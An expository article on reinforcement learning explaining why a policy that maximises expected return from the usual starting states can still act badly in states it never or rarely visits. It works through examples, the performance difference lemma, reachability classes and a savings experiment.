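# Policies that are optimal on average over starting states but not in every state

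## Decision processes, policies and value

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make a sequence of decisions from the rewards that follow them. Developers usually judge an agent by the total reward it collects, averaged over the situations in which it may start. An agent can have the highest possible average and still act badly in a situation that it never reaches from those starts, because its behavior there does not affect the average. This flaw does no harm until something puts the agent in that situation, such as a fault or an owner switching it on in a different room.

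The mathematics behind this is older than the field. Richard Bellman set it out in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (1954), and its intended uses included production planning and scheduling patients at a clinic. *Discrete Dynamic Programming* (Blackwell, 1962) described the finite version in terms that have hardly changed since. Once a day, say, someone observes the state of a system and picks an action. The state and action determine an immediate income and the probabilities of tomorrow's state. The problem is to choose actions that maximize the total expected income, with later income counting for less.

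### The model

The modern name for this model is a Markov decision process. It consists of:

- a set of states s;
- a set of actions a;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- rewards r(s, a), the number the agent receives for taking action a in state s;
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, so that a reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as the same reward now;
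- a start distribution μ, where μ(s) is the probability that an episode begins in state s.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. Notation varies between authors, especially for the start distribution. For example, Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, writes it as p₀ and uses μ for something else.

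A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of taking each action a in each state s. A deterministic policy puts all the probability in each state on one action. Bellman worked with policies because someone who knows what to do in the current state doesn't need a complete plan of future decisions. A policy must still cover every state, including states the agent will never visit.

A small process, which Grand-Clément uses with other labels, illustrates the definitions. Episodes begin in a state called *start*. Going left leads to *safe*, where the agent stays forever and receives a reward of ½ at each step. Going right leads to *junction*. From *junction*, going left leads to *good* with probability ¾ and to *bad* with probability ¼, while going right leads to *good* with probability ¼ and to *bad* with probability ¾. The agent then stays in that state forever, receiving +1 at each step in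 *good* or −1 at each step in *bad*. There are no other rewards, and γ is ½.

### Value

The return of an episode is the discounted sum of its rewards. The value of a state under a policy is the return to expect from it:

V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s ]

V(s) is the average return from starting in state s and following the policy. This definition does not depend on the start distribution μ, so V(s) has a meaning even where μ(s) is zero.

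The action value fixes the first action and leaves the rest to the policy:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Comparing Q across the actions in a state shows whether a different first action would have been better than the one the policy chose.

The optimal value is the best that any policy achieves from a state:

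V*(s) = max over all policies of V(s)

V*(s) is the highest expected return any policy can achieve from state s. A policy's gap at s is V*(s) − V(s), where V(s) is the policy's own expected return from s.

The optimal values satisfy the Bellman equation:

V*(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′) ]

The best return from s comes from the action that maximizes the immediate reward plus the discounted optimal value afterwards. In the example, *safe* has value 1, *good* has 2 and *bad* has −2. Going left at *junction* is therefore worth ½ × (¾ × 2 − ¼ × 2) = ½, and going right is worth −½. At *start*, going left is worth ½ × 1 = ½, and going right is worth ½ × ½ = ¼, even if the agent then goes left at *junction*.

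### Two meanings of "optimal"

The start-averaged return of a policy is its value averaged over the start distribution:

J = Σₛ μ(s) V(s)

Two definitions of the best policy are in use, and everything later depends on keeping them apart.

| | Condition on the policy | Depends on μ? |
|---|---|---|
| μ-optimal | its J is the highest that any policy achieves, for one given μ | yes |
| Uniformly optimal | V(s) = V*(s) in every state s | no |

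Grand-Clément defines optimality in every state as optimality for all start distributions at once. The two are equivalent because a start distribution can put all its probability on any single state.

In the example, policies A and B both go left at *start*, but at *junction* policy A goes left and policy B goes right.

| State | V* | V under policy A | V under policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *start* | ½ | ½ | ½ |
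| *junction* | ½ | ½ | −½ |
| *safe* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *good* | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| *bad* | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Every episode begins in *start*, so J is ½ for both A and B. No policy does better, so both are μ-optimal. Only A is uniformly optimal, because B's value at *junction* is 1 below the optimum. If one episode in ten began at *junction* instead, J would stay at ½ for A and fall to 0.4 for B.

The literature uses the unqualified word "optimal" both for policies that are best on average over starting states and for policies that are best in every state. Grand-Clément uses it only in the first sense. RL Theory's lecture notes, *The Fundamental Theorem*, use it only in the second, for a policy that maximises value in every state. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the agent's goal as maximising the expected sum of rewards from its initial state, which is the first sense with a single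 starting state. Readers told that a method "finds an optimal policy" therefore need to check which sense the author means.

Bellman's principle of optimality gives the uniform definition. According to Bellman, an optimal policy makes the best possible choices from whichever state it has reached, no matter where the process began or what the first choices were. The policy must therefore act optimally even after poor first decisions. Policy B fails this test because, if the first decision is to go right, it then picks the wrong branch at *junction*.

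*An Informal Look at the Principle of Optimality* gives a counterexample to one reading of the principle, using a policy that is optimal on average but not in every state. At the second stage, the policy takes a foolish action in a state that it can reach, but only with probability zero. The principle holds if optimality is redefined, but the new definition is weaker. The article recommends arguing from the optimality equations or the criterion itself rather than from the principle.

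Game theory has the same distinction. Grand-Clément compares uniform optimality with subgame perfect equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others' even in parts of the game that play never reaches. An ordinary Nash equilibrium does not guarantee this.

A mixture of two μ-optimal policies can fail to be μ-optimal. Suppose that left from the start leads to room 1 and right leads to room 2. In room 1, left leads to the goal and right to a dead end, and in room 2 it is the other way round. "Always left" and "always right" both reach the goal from the start, so both are μ-optimal. A policy that tosses a coin between left and right in each state ends in the dead end half the time, because each original policy chooses the wrong action in the room it never enters, and the mixture enters both rooms. Grand-Clément proves that any mixture of two uniformly optimal policies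 that depend only on the current state is also uniformly optimal.

### Why a best policy for every state exists

In a finite process with discounting, a policy does not have to give up value in one state to gain it in another. A uniformly optimal policy always exists, and it can be deterministic and depend only on the current state. Given V*, such a policy can be obtained by choosing in each state an action that attains the maximum in the Bellman equation. There may be several uniformly optimal policies, but they all have the same values, V*. Policies that are only μ-optimal all have the same J, but their values can differ in some states.

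Given the transition probabilities and rewards, the two classical algorithms find policies that are optimal or nearly optimal in every state. Value iteration starts with any guess at the values and repeatedly replaces the value of every state with the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. Each sweep multiplies the largest error in any state by at most γ, so ten sweeps cut it about a thousandfold when γ is ½, but the same cut can take nearly 700 sweeps when γ is 0.99. The user stops when the error is small and chooses the best action in each state under the resulting values. If no value is wrong by more than ε, the value of this policy is within 2εγ/(1 − γ) of V* in every state. Policy iteration computes the current policy's values exactly, switches every state to the action that looks best under those values, and repeats until the policy stops changing, at which point it is exactly optimal.

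Neither algorithm uses μ. Both update every state on every pass, including states that no episode can reach, so the policies they find also behave well in those states. This takes little computation when there are few states. A process with 100 states and two actions has 2¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, too many to compare one by one, while a sweep of value iteration takes on the order of 20,000 arithmetic operations.

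### Why training maximises J instead

A sweep over all states needs a list of the states and a table of transition probabilities, and neither is available when the state is a camera image or a long text. In such cases, developers write the policy as a function with adjustable parameters θ, typically a neural network, and search for good parameters directly. *AgentGym-RL* (2025), which trains language models to act over many steps, contrasts this approach with methods that first estimate values and then derive a policy from them.

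Such a search needs a score for each candidate. J can rank any two policies because it is a single number. The values V(s) are a list of numbers, so when one policy is better in some states and worse in others, neither ranks above the other. J is also easy to measure by running some episodes from the usual starts and averaging their returns, as *Reflective Prompted Policy Optimization* (2026) does to score each set of parameters it tries.

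The direction in which to move the parameters can come from the same episodes. The probability of an episode is a product: μ(s₀) for the start, then a factor π(a | s) for each action and a factor P(s′ | s, a) for each transition. Only the policy factors depend on θ. When one differentiates the logarithm of the product, the start and transition terms vanish, and what remains is

∇J = E[ R Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

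where R is the return of the episode. Read: make the actions in an episode more likely in proportion to the return that followed. The expectation is an average over episodes that the current policy generates, so a developer can estimate it by sampling, with no formula for the environment. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, trace the main policy-gradient methods for language models back to this one objective. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, explain the appeal of the family in similar terms: it works with any policy that one can differentiate, and a simulator is enough to run it.

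Thomas, Jordan and colleagues (2019), in *Classical Policy Gradient*, argue that maximising return from the start does not preserve Bellman's principle. The two aims can conflict when the policy has too few parameters to set each state's action separately, because a change that improves return from the start may reduce return from later states. They expect the conflict to be sharpest when γ is small and episodes begin in only a few states. The existence theorem does not rule out this conflict, because it covers all policies and a network may be unable to represent the uniformly optimal ones. Thomas and colleagues propose maximising the average of V over the states that the policy visits instead, but concede that this objective does not restore the classical ordering of policies either.

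### The visitation distribution

One more definition shows exactly which states J takes into account. The visitation distribution of a policy is

d(s) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s)

with episodes starting from μ. Read: the share of its discounted time that the policy spends in s. The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. RL Theory leaves it out and counts state-action pairs, under the name "discounted occupancy measure". The start-averaged return is then a weighted sum of rewards:

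J = 1/(1 − γ) × Σₛ d(s) Σₐ π(a | s) r(s, a)

In the example, policies A and B both have d equal to ½ at *start*, ½ at *safe* and 0 elsewhere, which gives J = 2 × ½ × ½ = ½, as before. The difference between A and B doesn't affect J because it is at *junction*, where d is 0. Since d depends on the policy as well as on μ, a policy that went right at *start* would give *junction* weight again.

In Grand-Clément's treatment, a formula recovers a policy from the discounted time it spends on each state-action pair by dividing that time by the total discounted time spent in the state. For a state the policy never visits, this would mean dividing zero by zero, so Grand-Clément assigns a uniformly random action there. Any other action would also work, because the choice doesn't affect J, the expected return averaged over starting states.

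If the start distribution gives every state some probability, a policy with the highest J, the expected value over starting states, also has the highest value in every state. But many tasks begin in only a few states, and a policy can then have the highest J without having the highest value in every state. The remaining questions are when such a policy is still optimal in every state, and what follows when it is not.

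## What maximising average return from the starting states guarantees

A robot begins every episode at Dock. It can move to Corridor or Ledge, and neither move brings a reward. At Corridor, "go" ends the episode with a reward of 10 and "stop" ends it with 0. At Ledge, "back off" ends the episode with 5 and "drive on" ends it with −100. The discount factor is 0.9.

The best action at Corridor is worth 10 and the best action at Ledge is worth 5. At Dock, one step earlier, moving to Corridor is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and moving to Ledge is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. V* at Dock is therefore 9, and since every episode starts there, 9 is also the highest possible J.

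With two actions in each of three states, there are eight deterministic policies. Each policy visits either Corridor or Ledge, so its action in the other state has no effect on J.

| Move from Dock | Action in the state it enters | Action in the state it misses | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| to Corridor | go | back off or drive on | 9 |
| to Corridor | stop | back off or drive on | 0 |
| to Ledge | back off | go or stop | 4.5 |
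| to Ledge | drive on | go or stop | −90 |

Two of the eight policies are μ-optimal, with an average return of 9. Both move to Corridor and choose "go" there. They differ only at Ledge, where the careful policy backs off and the reckless policy drives on. Only the careful policy is uniformly optimal. The reckless policy has a value of −100 at Ledge, where V* is 5, so its gap there is 105. This gap does not reduce the return as long as every episode starts at Dock and every move succeeds, but if someone sets the robot down at Ledge, the reckless policy drives it off.

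Larger problems have far more such policies. Suppose the best route leaves k states unvisited, each with two actions. Then 2ᵏ deterministic policies follow that route and differ only in the unvisited states, and all have the same J. If one action is strictly better in each unvisited state, exactly one of these policies is uniformly optimal. With 20 unvisited states, that is one policy in 1,048,576. The probability of getting a good policy depends on how the developer trains the agent, not on this ratio.

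### Where a shortfall in J comes from

The example suggests a general rule: J constrains a policy in the states it visits and nowhere else. The proof uses Q*(s, a), the action value when every later action is optimal:

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′)

The difference V*(s) − Q*(s, a) is the loss from action a alone. It is never negative, because V*(s) is the largest Q* value in s. The gap at s also includes the loss from any mistakes the policy makes later.

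Write J* for the highest J that any policy achieves. A result known as the performance difference lemma then gives

J* − J(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × Σₛ d(s) Σₐ π(a | s) [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)]

A policy's shortfall is the sum of the losses from its actions, each weighted by the discounted time the policy spends in the state where it takes that action. The visitation distribution d is that of π itself, not of an optimal policy.

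The proof takes four steps.

1. Follow π from a state s₀ and add up γᵗV*(sₜ) − γᵗ⁺¹V*(sₜ₊₁) over all steps t. Each term cancels part of the next, and the sum is V*(s₀).
2. Subtract the discounted rewards from both sides. The left side is now V*(s₀) minus the return, and the right side is the sum of γᵗ[V*(sₜ) − rₜ − γV*(sₜ₊₁)].
3. Take expectations. The left side becomes the gap at s₀. On the right, rₜ + γV*(sₜ₊₁) averages to Q*(sₜ, aₜ) for a given state and action, so each bracket becomes the loss from one action.
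4. Group the terms by state. The total discounted weight of state s is d(s)/(1 − γ). Averaging over starting states then turns the left side into J* − J(π), because a uniformly optimal policy achieves V* from every start.

Kakade and Langford (2002) prove the lemma for any two policies in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. The version above compares π with a uniformly optimal policy. The cancellation in the first step doesn't depend on any property specific to V*, and *On the Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent with Temporal Difference Evaluation* (2025) uses it to prove a version of the lemma for an arbitrary function of the state.

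We can check the formula on the worst policies in the table, which move to Ledge and drive on. Their visitation distribution is 0.1 at Dock and 0.09 at Ledge, and the remaining 0.81 falls after the episode has ended. Moving to Ledge loses 9 − 4.5 = 4.5, and driving on loses 105. The shortfall is therefore 10 × (0.1 × 4.5 + 0.09 × 105) = 99, which is the difference between 9 and −90. The reckless policy would also lose 105 by driving on, but its d(Ledge) is 0, so its shortfall is 0.

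### The exact condition for μ-optimality

No term in the formula is negative, so the sum is zero only if every term is zero. A policy is therefore μ-optimal if and only if, in every state it visits, it takes only actions whose Q* equals V*. It can take any action in other states.

A μ-optimal policy also has the best possible value in every state it visits, including states it enters late or rarely. Any state the policy can enter from a visited state is also visited, so its actions remain optimal from there on. Stachurski, Yang and Yang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming*, prove that a policy that is optimal from one state is optimal from every state it can reach from there. The result covers the whole state space when the policy can get from any state to any other, a property called irreducibility.

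Stachurski and colleagues also give a two-state process in which a policy can be optimal from one state but not from the other. The agent never leaves the state it starts in, and the discount factor is 0.9. In state 2 the reward is 2 at each step. In state 1 the agent chooses a reward of 0 or 1 at each step. A policy that always chooses 0 in state 1 has the best possible value from state 2, which is 20, but its value from state 1 is 0, when it could be 10.

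The condition uses V* to evaluate actions, and using the policy's own values instead can give a different answer. For example, one policy moves to Ledge and backs off, but would choose "stop" at Corridor. Under its own values, moving to Corridor is worth 0 and moving to Ledge is worth 4.5, so every action it takes looks like the best available. Yet its J is 4.5, half the maximum. Changing only its move at Dock lowers J to 0, and changing only its action at Corridor leaves J the same, but changing both raises J to 9.

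Grand-Clément states that if a policy is not uniformly optimal, changing its action in some single state will raise its value there without lowering its value anywhere. But if the policy's average return J is below the maximum, raising J may require changes in two or more states at once. A bad action in an unvisited state is therefore harmless to J only once J is at its maximum, because below the maximum it can make a better route through that state look worthless.

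The condition has an older form in the mathematics of gambling. Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage called a strategy "thrifty" if it never gives up any of the best value still available, and "equalizing" if the value still to be won shrinks to zero over time. Karatzas and Sudderth (2010), in *Two Characterizations of Optimality in Dynamic Programming*, state that under very general conditions a plan is optimal exactly when it has both properties. The course notes *Thirfty and equalizing policies* (2023) apply the idea to discounted rewards. A policy is thrifty from a given start if, with probability one, every action it takes is a best action in the state it has reached. The notes describe this as making no "immediate, irremediable mistakes" along any history.

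When rewards are bounded and γ is below 1, every policy is equalizing, so a policy is optimal exactly when it is thrifty. Without discounting, a thrifty policy can fail to be optimal. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 and finish, or wait and face the same choice again. Waiting is thrifty because the best available value stays at 1, but an agent that waits forever receives nothing.

A safety objective does not by itself extend the guarantee to more states. *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros, 2009) studies policies that maximise the probability of reaching a target before entering an unsafe region, as when an aircraft must reach its destination without a collision. Its condition for thrift again concerns the actions along the paths that the policy follows from its start. A controller could have the highest possible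 probability of arriving safely and still respond badly in a position that it never reaches on its own flights.

"With probability one" allows exceptions when the state is a continuous quantity, such as a position. Any exact position may then have probability zero, so a policy can act badly at isolated points without lowering J. The foolish action in *An Informal Look at the Principle of Optimality* is an example. Stachurski and colleagues rule out such exceptions for policies whose actions vary continuously with the state. Under their assumptions, the gap also varies continuously, so a gap at one point would extend to nearby points. If the policy enters every neighbourhood of that point with positive probability, the gap would lower J.

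### Start distributions that cover every state

The shortfall can also be written as an average of gaps over the starting states:

J* − J(π) = Σₛ μ(s) [V*(s) − V(s)]

If μ(s) is positive in every state, the sum is zero only when every gap is zero, so a μ-optimal policy is also uniformly optimal. The visitation distribution gives the same result, because the first step of the episode alone makes d(s) at least (1 − γ)μ(s). In the example, if 1% of episodes start at Ledge and the rest at Dock, the reckless policy's J is 0.01 × 105 = 1.05 below the maximum, so the policy is no longer μ-optimal. No episode has to start at Corridor, because the best policy goes there anyway.

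The argument assumes that the developer searches over all policies. Kakade and Langford note that when the search is restricted to a class of policies, the best policy in that class for one start distribution may perform poorly under another.

Zero weights can cause more serious errors in linear programming, a classical planning method. It minimises a weighted sum of state values v(s), subject to v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) for every state and action. The solution is V* if every state has a positive weight, but if the weights are μ and some are zero, it may overstate the values of those states.

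Grand-Clément shows this with the earlier process, in which the agent goes left from *start* to *safe* or right to *junction*. If all the weight is on *start*, *junction* has zero weight, and the method can return a value of 1 for it, where V* is ½. Going right at *start* then looks as good as going left. A policy that breaks the tie by going right is not even μ-optimal, because it earns ¼ while the best policy earns ½.

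### When J is close to the maximum

Training rarely reaches the exact maximum, so a developer also needs to know what a nearly maximal J guarantees. *On the Dubins and Savage Characterization of Optimal Strategies* (Sudderth, 1972) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a strategy to be within a chosen distance ε of optimal, a case that Dubins and Savage had not considered.

Guarantees for learned policies often concern averages because, as Agarwal and colleagues point out, the supervised learning methods used to fit these policies typically bound the expected error under some distribution of inputs, not the worst error over all inputs.

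An average guarantee does imply something about individual states. Every term in the weighted sum of gaps is non-negative, so no single term can exceed the total:

V*(s) − V(s) ≤ (J* − J(π)) / μ(s)

The gap at a starting state is at most the shortfall in J divided by the probability of starting there. If 1% of episodes start at Ledge and a policy's J is within 0.1 of the maximum, its gap at Ledge is at most 0.1/0.01 = 10. This rules out the reckless policy, whose gap is 105, but not a policy that drives on about 9.5% of the time.

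If only one episode in 10,000 starts at Ledge, the bound becomes 0.1/0.0001 = 1,000. No policy in the example can have a gap above 105 at Ledge, so the bound rules out no policies. The reckless policy's J is only 0.0105 below the maximum, well within the tolerance of 0.1. To exclude this policy, the developer would have to require J to be less than 0.0105 below the maximum.

This bound can't be tightened in general, because if a policy has no gap in any starting state except s, the gap at s equals the shortfall divided by μ(s). Calculating the bound requires J*, which a developer usually doesn't know for a large problem. The developer can use an upper limit on J* instead, but this loosens the bound by the difference between that limit and J*, divided by μ(s).

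A similar bound covers states that the policy enters later in an episode. An inequality in the proof by Stachurski and colleagues implies that μ(s) can be replaced by γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s), the discounted probability that the policy is in state s at step t. The guarantee is therefore weakest for rare states late in an episode.

### Zero weight and tiny weight

So far every move has succeeded. Suppose instead that the robot sometimes slips, so that the move to Corridor lands it on Ledge with probability 0.001. The J of each policy becomes:

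- careful: 0.9 × (0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 5) = 8.9955
- reckless: 0.9 × (0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 100) = 8.901

The difference is 0.0945, about 1% of the return. Both policies now visit Ledge, so only the careful one is μ-optimal. In principle, slips remove the problem because they give every state positive weight, so a policy that exactly maximises J must act optimally in all of them.

The developer has to detect a difference of 1%. Both policies earn exactly 9 in an episode without a slip, so a test can separate them only if it includes a slip. The chance of seeing at least one slip in n episodes is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which reaches 95% at about 2,995 episodes. A test of 1,000 episodes has a 37% chance of containing no slips. Even with slips, the standard error of the reckless policy's average return over 1,000 episodes is about 0.1, as large as the difference between the policies. A fleet of robots running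 the reckless policy for a million episodes will slip and fall about 1,000 times.

The table shows how the difference and the amount of testing change with the probability of a slip.

| Probability of a slip | Difference in J | Episodes for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.945 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 0.0945 | 2,995 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000945 | about 3 million |
| 0 | 0 | no number is enough |

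If a state has zero weight, J is the same for good and bad behaviour there, so more episodes from the same starts, a more accurate estimate of J or a better optimiser cannot reveal the difference. If the weight is tiny but not zero, J is higher for the better behaviour, but the difference may be smaller than the error in any practical test. More episodes then help, though the number needed grows as the weight shrinks. A developer needs to know which case applies before deciding what to do about a gap. For example, a simulator that leaves out slips gives Ledge zero weight even if real robots slip once in a thousand moves.

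Even a unique best policy can have an average return only slightly higher than another policy's. *Instance-Optimality in Interactive Decision Making* (2023) proves this for episodes of fixed length. If returns lie between 0 and 1, changing the best policy's action only in the state it visits least often lowers its average return by at most the probability of visiting that state. So if a unique best policy visits some state once in a million episodes, another policy's average return is within one millionth of its own.

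Tiny weights slow training as well as testing. Each state's contribution to the policy gradient is proportional to d(s), so a rarely visited state has little influence on how the parameters change. Kakade and Langford say the fundamental problem with policy gradient methods is that their objective is "insensitive to policy improvement at unlikely states". One of their examples is a row of states in which two of the three actions move the agent away from the goal. With 50 states, a random policy takes about 10¹⁵ steps on average to reach the goal. Until it does, any sensible estimate of the gradient is zero, even though the true gradient is not.

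A state's weight can also become tiny during training. In another of Kakade and Langford's examples, a policy initially spends 80% of its time in one state and 20% in another. Learning in the more common state makes the agent more likely to stay there, so it learns less in the other. The share of time it spends in the less common state falls as low as one part in ten million, while the average reward stays nearly flat for a long time. Kakade and Langford accept that the method might eventually find a good policy, but doubt it would do so in a reasonable number of steps.

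## Working out which states a policy can reach

Maximising J guarantees good behaviour only in the states that the resulting policy visits, so anyone who has to approve a policy needs to know which states those are. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sort the states of a process into three classes:

- on-policy states, which the agent encounters with probability greater than α when it follows its own policy from the usual starts;
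- off-policy states, which are not on-policy but which the agent would encounter with probability greater than α under some other policy;
- unreachable states, which no policy encounters with probability greater than α.

The evaluator chooses α, a small positive number.

Adding a Stairwell behind a door that the robot cannot open gives the Dock example all three classes. Someone could carry the robot there, so Stairwell is a state, but no policy reaches it from Dock. Under both the careful and the reckless policy, Dock and Corridor are on-policy, Ledge is off-policy and Stairwell is unreachable. The table shows how single changes to the example affect the classes.

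| Situation | Dock | Corridor | Ledge | Stairwell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy moves to Corridor | on-policy | on-policy | off-policy | unreachable |
| The policy moves to Ledge instead | on-policy | off-policy | on-policy | unreachable |
| Every episode starts at Ledge | unreachable | unreachable | on-policy | unreachable |
| Moves to Corridor sometimes slip onto Ledge | on-policy | on-policy | on-policy | unreachable |
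| The door is open, and moves to Corridor sometimes end in Stairwell | on-policy | on-policy | off-policy | on-policy |

A state therefore has no class of its own. Its class depends on the policy, the start distribution and the transition probabilities.

The last two rows assume that the accident is more likely than α. If α is 0.01 and one move in 1,000 slips, Ledge still counts as off-policy, although a large fleet would land there regularly. An evaluator should therefore set α according to how many episodes the agent will run in use, which may be far more than it runs in a test.

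Witty and colleagues count something as a state only if the transition probabilities are defined for it. Most random patterns of pixels correspond to no situation in a video game, so they are not states of the game at all, reachable or unreachable. But an unreachable state can be an ordinary one. In one of their examples, an agent crosses a grid from left to right, moving one column to the right at every step, either straight or diagonally. It can never enter the upper left corner, but if placed there, it could still reach the goal.

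### Finding the classes

When α is zero, two simple searches can find the classes from a list of the possible transitions, without the exact probabilities. The first starts with the states where μ is positive, adds every state that the policy's actions can lead to, and repeats until there is nothing to add. This gives the on-policy states, which *Topological Value Iteration Algorithms* (2014) treats as a network called the policy graph. The second search allows every available action and finds all the reachable states.

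The first search has to be repeated whenever the policy changes, because the new policy may visit different states. The planning algorithm in *A Heuristic Search Approach to Planning with Continuous Resources in Stochastic Domains* (2014) repeats it during planning, each time the best policy changes. The result of the second search stays valid until the starting states or transitions change.

Many processes have too many states to list. *Structured Reachability Analysis for Markov Decision Processes* (Boutilier, Brafman and Geib, 2013) describes a method that works with the variables that describe a state instead. It calculates which values of these variables can occur, alone and in combination. In the paper's factory example, two parts go into a larger assembly. If the factory starts without enough material for either part, the assembly can never be completed, so a planner can drop the related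 variables from the problem. The user chooses how many variables the method considers together. Considering more of them rules out more states but takes more computation.

Experience alone cannot prove that a state is unreachable. If a policy never enters a state in a million independent episodes, we can be 95% confident that its probability of entering that state is below about three in a million per episode. This bound does not apply to other policies. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018) show in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* that this uncertainty can also hinder learning, because some algorithms treat unvisited states as potentially highly rewarding and so continue to explore in search of states that no policy can reach.

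Fruit and colleagues give two examples of unreachable states. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem, the state is a car's position and velocity. The car can reach the left edge of the track only by moving left, so it is never there with a rightward velocity, although the usual state space includes that combination. In the game Breakout, a wall with a hole in the middle is a valid image, but it cannot occur in a game that starts with a solid wall.

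Their own algorithm has to guess, assuming that an action cannot lead to an unvisited state once the agent has tried the action enough times without getting there. After a million steps in a process with 100 state-action pairs, the threshold is about 100 tries. It rises as learning continues, so the algorithm later reconsiders transitions that it had ruled out.

### When optimality in one state carries over to others

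When states are continuous, as positions are, we need a more careful definition of reaching for the rule that optimality carries over to every state the policy reaches. Stachurski and colleagues call a state y reachable from x if the policy, starting from x, has a positive chance of entering every neighbourhood of y, however small, at some step.

With this definition, optimality carries over if the policy is continuous, meaning that a small change in the state never causes a jump in the action. Rewards must also be bounded, and rewards, transitions and the range of available actions must vary continuously.

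The proof follows the gap, V* − V, along the policy's path:

1. The gap is never negative. The gap at x is at least γⁿ times the average gap n steps later, because any return lost later is also lost from x.
2. If the policy is optimal at x, the gap there is zero, so the average gap is zero at every later step.
3. If a reachable state y had a positive gap, continuity would extend it to a neighbourhood that the policy sometimes enters. The average gap at some step would then be positive, which contradicts step 2.

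If the policy can reach every state from every other, meaning its transitions are irreducible, a developer could in principle train from one starting state and get a policy that is optimal in every state. Stachurski and colleagues also prove a version without the continuity condition, but it requires a positive probability of hitting each exact state, which is impossible when the state is a continuous quantity.

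The usual alternative is to assume a broad start distribution μ. In *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods*, Bhandari and Russo (2019) assume that μ covers every region in which an optimal policy spends time. Stachurski and colleagues object that this assumption is hard to check because the developer does not yet know the optimal policy.

Irreducibility can also be hard to check, because the trained policy itself must be able to reach every state from every other state. If the robot returned to Dock after each task instead of ending the episode, it would be possible to get from any of the three original states to any other, but the reckless policy would still never visit Ledge.

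*Achieving ε⁻² Sample Complexity for Single-Loop Actor-Critic under Minimal Assumptions* (2026) points out that in a connected process, any policy that gives every action a positive probability is irreducible. Such a policy is rarely optimal, however, because it sometimes takes inferior actions. For an optimal policy, irreducibility usually has to come from randomness in the environment.

### The savings experiment

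Stachurski and colleagues tested their results on a household that decides how much of its wealth to spend. If it has wealth w and spends c, its wealth in the next period is

w′ = η(w − c) + y

where η is a random return on savings and y is random income. The reward for spending c is −1/c, so extra spending is worth less to a household that already spends a lot. A neural network chose the spending for each level of wealth. Every training episode started from wealth 1, and the training method adjusted the network to raise the average return from that start alone. For comparison, the researchers computed a solution for all levels of wealth with a classical method on a fine grid.

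In the first version, returns and income could take any non-negative value, so every policy could reach every region of wealth. The network's spending and values closely matched the grid solution across the range shown, and did so again when training started from wealth 50.

In the second version, returns were between 0.5 and 0.8 and income was between 1 and 8. Even if a household with wealth w spends nothing, it has at most 0.8w + 8 in the next period. This maximum equals w when w = 8/(1 − 0.8) = 40, and it is below 40 whenever w is. Wealth above 40 is therefore unreachable from wealth 1, but the researchers deliberately kept it in the state space.

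As the theory predicts, the network trained from wealth 1 was close to optimal at low wealth and clearly worse at the high levels it could not reach, and more training did not fix this. Training stopped only after 150 episodes in a row without improvement.

The network's own limit was below 40 because it always spent something. For example, a household that starts with wealth of 1 and spends half its wealth each period can never exceed 8/(1 − 0.4), or about 13.3. Levels between 13.3 and 40 would be off-policy for that household, and levels above 40 would be unreachable.

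Starting from wealth 50 widened the range in which the network did well, but it still did badly at very high wealth. In the sample paths the researchers plotted, the household that began with 50 soon had about as much wealth as the one that began with 1, so the richer start added only a few periods of experience at high wealth.

The second version is strong evidence that a network can fail in states its policy never reaches. The first version's success is harder to interpret, because the theorem applies to a policy that is exactly optimal at its start, and a trained network is only close to optimal. A network that falls slightly short at wealth 1 could still be far from optimal at a wealth level the household rarely reaches. The good match there may be partly due to how smoothly this network extended its spending rule to higher wealth.

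### What widens reach after deployment

Some changes after deployment only replace the policy's actions with other available actions. For example, a control error may select the wrong action, or a person may drive a robot for half the task and then hand over. Some policy could have produced the resulting behaviour, so it can lead only to states that were already reachable. Changes to the starting states or transitions can also make new states reachable.

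| Change after deployment | What it alters | Classes of state it can lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in choosing actions | the actions taken | off-policy |
| An operator or another agent hands over mid-task, using the same controls | the actions taken | off-policy |
| Retraining | the policy | off-policy |
| Episodes begin somewhere new | the start distribution | off-policy or unreachable |
| Physical noise that the model left out | the transitions | off-policy or unreachable |
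| Other agents nearby behave differently | the transitions | off-policy or unreachable |
| A hardware fault | the transitions | off-policy or unreachable |

Witty and colleagues use random actions, human players and other trained agents to put a game-playing agent into off-policy states for testing. They note that people may play for novelty or entertainment instead of the reward. A person can therefore hand control to the agent in a state that no agent trained on the reward would have reached.

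A new starting state may be reachable or unreachable from the old ones. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch et al., 2024) illustrates the difference with a grid of four rooms, in which the doorways and the goal stay fixed during an episode. Moving the agent to a different square gives a reachable start, because the agent could have walked there, while moving a doorway gives an unreachable one, because no action moves doorways. A policy that is optimal in every reachable state is therefore optimal from any reachable new start, but it may not be optimal in a new layout.

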